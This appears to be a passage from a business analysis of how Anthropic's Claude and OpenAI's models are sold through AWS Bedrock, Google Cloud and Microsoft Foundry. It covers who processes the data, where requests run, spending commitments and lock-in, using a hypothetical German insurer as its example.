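Amazon has good reasons not to abuse its position. Doing so would damage its own investment, and Rijo notes that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic stake than from advertising. Slower Claude sales would also reduce Amazon's fees. But these reasons protect Anthropic only while its success is worth more to Amazon than the sales Amazon's own models could win.

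The Claude Platform on AWS adds modestly to Anthropic's existing dependence on Amazon. Anthropic would owe the $110 billion without it, and AWS already billed customers who used Bedrock. The added dependence comes from customers who would otherwise have bought directly from Anthropic and now pay through Amazon. Anthropic has limited this risk by keeping these customers' contracts and usage data and by using the same request format on both routes.

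The arrangement is still uneven because AWS's customer terms let it discontinue Claude Platform on AWS at any time, while Anthropic would have to keep paying the AWS minimum until 2036. AWS's private agreement with Anthropic may be stricter, but nothing published shows that it is. If AWS did close the platform, the insurer's developers could move their software to the direct Claude API fairly easily, but its finance department would have a harder time because it couldn't transfer the money promised to AWS.

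## Rival models on AWS and Claude on rival clouds

The insurer can spend the money it has promised to AWS on Claude or on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of Anthropic's main competitors. AWS began offering the most capable of them in Bedrock eight days after announcing its April agreement with Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also sell Claude on their clouds, so neither AWS nor Anthropic depends solely on the other.

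### How OpenAI's models reached Bedrock

OpenAI had an exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft until spring 2026, when it revised the terms to let other providers distribute its models. On 28 April, AWS opened limited previews of OpenAI's latest models, its coding agent Codex, and a hosted agent service called Bedrock Managed Agents (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026).

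The models and Codex became generally available in early June. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), customers could use GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at OpenAI's own prices and count the spending toward their AWS commitments. Amazon (2026) later added the three GPT-5.6 models on the same terms.

Customers pay for Codex by the token, without buying a licence for each developer. If the insurer gave 40 programmers access and only ten used Codex in a month, it would pay only for the tokens those ten used. Programmers can use Codex from the command line, in a desktop application or in the Visual Studio Code editor.

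OpenAI told Codex customers in April that Bedrock processes all of their data. Amazon says the GPT-5.6 models have the same kind of protection against access by AWS staff that it describes for Claude. AWS keeps inference in the region the customer selects, according to its *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026).

That last term could matter to the German insurer, because Bedrock can't keep requests to the newer Claude models in Frankfurt. If AWS offers a suitable OpenAI model there, the insurer could keep its medical letters in Germany without installing any hardware. It would first need to check which regions offer the model.

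### OpenAI and Claude compared on AWS

| | OpenAI's latest models in Bedrock | Claude in Bedrock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release | June 2026 | September 2023 |
| Who runs the model | AWS | AWS |
| Who processes prompts and answers | AWS | AWS |
| Price | Same as from OpenAI | Same as from Anthropic, or 10% more with restricted routing |
| Where requests run | The region the customer selects | One region, a wider area or worldwide, depending on the model and region |
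| First preview of hosted agents | April 2026 | December 2026 |

The main difference, which the table doesn't show, is that Claude is also available outside Bedrock, through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs. AWS and OpenAI put all three of their April products inside Bedrock. This makes lawyers' work easier because AWS is the data processor, but developers have to wait for AWS to add OpenAI's newer tools.

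AWS announced hosted agents for OpenAI's models seven months before it announced them for Claude. The practical lead was smaller, because AWS still listed Bedrock Managed Agents under "What's next" when OpenAI's models became generally available in June. Claude customers had been able to use Anthropic's hosted agents through Claude Platform on AWS since 11 May.

Six new Claude models in a row reached Bedrock on their launch dates between July and November. OpenAI's record on AWS is less clear. The OpenAI models that AWS introduced in April spent about five weeks in preview, but one release isn't enough to predict how quickly later ones will arrive. A customer who wants a GPT-6 model should check that AWS offers it in the region they need before planning around it.

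AWS added Claude to its on-premises AI Factories separately, so OpenAI's models being available in AWS's regions doesn't mean that a customer can run them on site. An organisation that needs them there should ask AWS for a written commitment.

In its notice of general availability, OpenAI also promised to bring AWS Daybreak, its project for changing how software is built and defended. Daybreak would compete with Anthropic's effort to sell Mythos to security teams.

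### What AWS gains from selling both

If the insurer's claims team replaced Claude with GPT-5.6, Anthropic would lose about $4,000 a month. AWS would keep the customer and continue to handle its permissions, logs and billing. It could also sell storage, search and content filters to the team, whichever model wrote the summaries.

Selling both also strengthens AWS in negotiations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can easily threaten to withhold a model when customers can choose the other's in the same console. A large customer can likewise use the choice to ask each developer for a discount.

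But the result matters to AWS because Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and Anthropic has committed to spending money on AWS. If many customers left Claude for OpenAI, Amazon could lose more on its investment than it gained in fees. Amazon would probably benefit most if OpenAI's models attracted customers who would otherwise have used Microsoft's cloud.

Amazon's reported growth doesn't show whether this is happening. The 170% rise in Bedrock spending came in a quarter that ended four weeks before the OpenAI preview opened, so Bedrock was already growing fast without OpenAI's models. To show what those models added, Amazon would have to break down later spending by model developer and say how many OpenAI customers were new to Bedrock.

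### Google now sells Claude in two ways

Google has for some time offered a version of Claude that it runs itself, much as AWS does with Bedrock. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic also made its own service generally available on Google's cloud. AWS was the first cloud to sell that service, which became generally available there about five months earlier as Claude Platform on AWS.

Google Cloud offers Claude through two services with nearly identical names. In Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed), Google runs Claude and is the data processor. In Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed), Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data, while Google handles sign-in and billing. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026), customers subscribe through Google Cloud Marketplace and use their Google credentials instead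 of API keys.

The Google-managed service has all the current models, including Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists many of the same gaps as Bedrock. Customers can't use Anthropic's code execution, web fetch, Agent Skills, stored files or Managed Agents. Some models do support fast mode, which Claude Platform on AWS lacks, and Google Cloud also advertises web search. AWS has the advantage for agents because its preview of Claude Managed Agents runs inside Bedrock.

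An insurer could keep requests within the EU on the Google-managed service for 10% more than global routing, the same surcharge as on Bedrock. But Google's single-region addresses work only with Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, so moving to Google wouldn't help a company that wants Opus 5.5 and must keep its data in one city.

This restriction also affects reserved capacity. Google Cloud advertises Provisioned Throughput, which reserves computing capacity for one customer at a fixed cost. According to Anthropic, it requires a single-region address. If so, customers can't reserve capacity for the newest Claude models on Google Cloud and have to share capacity with other customers at busy times.

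Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* promises that the service Anthropic manages will have all Claude models and capabilities "at launch". Anthropic made AWS customers a similar promise in May, but they then waited 18 weeks for scheduled agents. Google's customers should test any new feature they need before relying on the promise. Inference on the service runs on Google Cloud, but Anthropic is still the data processor.

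### On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic runs both versions

Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its service for AI models on the Azure cloud. It offers two versions, "hosted on Azure" and "hosted on Anthropic", and Anthropic runs both. Microsoft says Anthropic is the data processor and provides the service-level agreement, which sets out how reliable the service must be.

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* recommends the Azure-hosted version to customers who want to keep inference in Azure, and the other version to those who need the full set of API features or a model that hasn't reached Azure yet. Anthropic hopes to remove the differences over time. Customers sign in with their Azure identities, and eligible customers can count the cost toward a spending commitment to Microsoft. Charges appear in Claude Consumption Units, as they do on Claude Platform on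 AWS.

| Cloud | Service | Who runs Claude and processes the data | Where Claude runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| AWS | Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, for new workspaces |
| Google Cloud | Google managed | Google | Google Cloud |
| Google Cloud | Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Azure | Hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure |
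| Microsoft Azure | Hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |

Foundry is the weakest of the three for the German insurer. Customers can choose global processing or a US data zone, but not a European one, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's safety staff may review content that automatic checks flag, so some data can leave Azure even in the Azure-hosted version.

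InfoQ quoted a practitioner on Reddit who said that a large Dutch bank wouldn't allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. The comment doesn't name the bank, so it is weak evidence of how many companies have refused. But the bank's objection is easy to understand, because a European company that wants its cloud provider to process its data can buy Claude that way from AWS or Google but not from Microsoft.

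Retirement dates for old models also depend on who runs the service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates for the direct API, both Foundry versions and the Anthropic-run services on AWS and Google Cloud. AWS and Google set their own dates for the versions they run. Requests fail once a model is retired, so an insurer that has spent months testing one version of Claude should look up the date for its own service.

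### Is Claude still the only frontier model on all three clouds?

In April 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude was the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. "Frontier" is a loose term for the most capable models. AWS customers couldn't use frontier models from OpenAI, the obvious rival, until the preview of 28 April, and Google Cloud didn't yet offer them.

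On 21 October, OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud. The preview included GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Microsoft was still OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud now all had OpenAI's models in some form.

Access to OpenAI's models on Google Cloud is still limited, though. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reported that customers needed an invitation and could use the models only for development and internal testing. Digital Matters found no published prices or regions, and Google described zero data retention as "coming soon". OpenAI planned a general release within weeks, but neither company appears to have announced one by early December.

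The statement therefore still holds only if previews don't count. They should count, because Anthropic itself counted Claude in Foundry, which was still in preview in April. Without it, Claude would have been on only two of the clouds. By the same standard, Claude stopped being the only such model on 21 October.

Claude still has the advantage for a customer who wants to put a model into production. If the insurer's parent group had subsidiaries on all three clouds, each could run its claims software on Claude today, while a subsidiary on Google Cloud could only test OpenAI's models. That advantage will end when OpenAI's models become generally available there, so it isn't a good reason for the group to commit to Claude for several years.

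Google makes a similar claim, that it is the only large cloud to sell Gemini, Claude and GPT. Google owns Gemini, so it can keep the claim true by not letting AWS or Microsoft sell it. The GPT models on Google's cloud are in preview, so this claim, like the earlier one, is true only if preview models count as being sold.

### Does a choice of models prevent lock-in?

A customer is locked in when it would prefer another supplier but switching would cost too much. Cloud companies present a choice of models as protection against lock-in. ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up* predicts that large companies will use several developers' models at once, perhaps Claude for complex reasoning and OpenAI's models for coding.

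The choice does protect customers from a model developer's decisions. If Anthropic raised its prices or withdrew a model, the insurer could move to OpenAI without leaving AWS. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic gives the defence contractor an even better reason to value this protection.

It does much less to protect customers from the cloud company. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google vice president, wrote in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* that the new Claude service gives developers more choice and helps them "consolidate AI workloads on Google Cloud". Google's commercial interest is fairly plain, since a customer with every model it wants in one place has less reason to open an account elsewhere.

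Suppose the insurer summarises letters with Claude in Bedrock and is considering two changes. It could replace Claude with an OpenAI model on Bedrock, or keep Claude and move to the Google-managed service:

| | Switch to OpenAI, stay on AWS | Keep Claude, move to Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Rewrite and test again | Mostly unchanged |
| Code that sends requests | Adapt to OpenAI's format | Small changes if it uses Anthropic's format |
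| Permissions and logs | Adjust | Build again on Google Cloud |
| Data processor | AWS | Google |
| Counts toward the AWS commitment | Yes | No |

Developers would do most of the work of replacing Claude with a rival model on AWS. They could run both models on the same thousand letters, compare the summaries and correct the prompts, perhaps in a few weeks. Moving Claude to Google Cloud would leave them little code to change, since Google accepts requests almost identical to Anthropic's own. But security staff would have to recreate the access rules and alerts, lawyers would have to approve a new data processor, and the claims data might have to move.

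Replacing identity and logging is a nuisance, but a company has to do it only once, and many large companies already have accounts on two clouds. The spending commitment is harder to escape. As long as the insurer faces a shortfall with AWS, each dollar of Claude it buys from Google could cost it two. Its developers can't change that before the contract ends.

So the argument that customers are tied to the cloud is stronger, at least for those with large commitments. A startup with no commitment and a small application can move between clouds fairly easily. Its main tie may be the time it has spent adjusting prompts to one model.

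Anthropic's own platform ties the customer to Anthropic rather than to AWS. Agent Skills and Managed Agents are available on Claude Platform on AWS, on Google's Anthropic-managed service and through the direct API. This should make it easier for a team that uses them to change clouds, although stored files and session histories may not move with the software. But relying on these features makes it harder to leave Claude, because OpenAI's models don't run in Anthropic's harness.

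The insurer can limit both kinds of dependence at modest cost. It should keep its prompts, a set of test letters and its important logs where it can export them, and run the tests on a second model every few months. It should also base its next AWS commitment on the storage and computing it is sure to need, leaving out any Claude usage it might later want to buy through another cloud, though this could mean a smaller discount.
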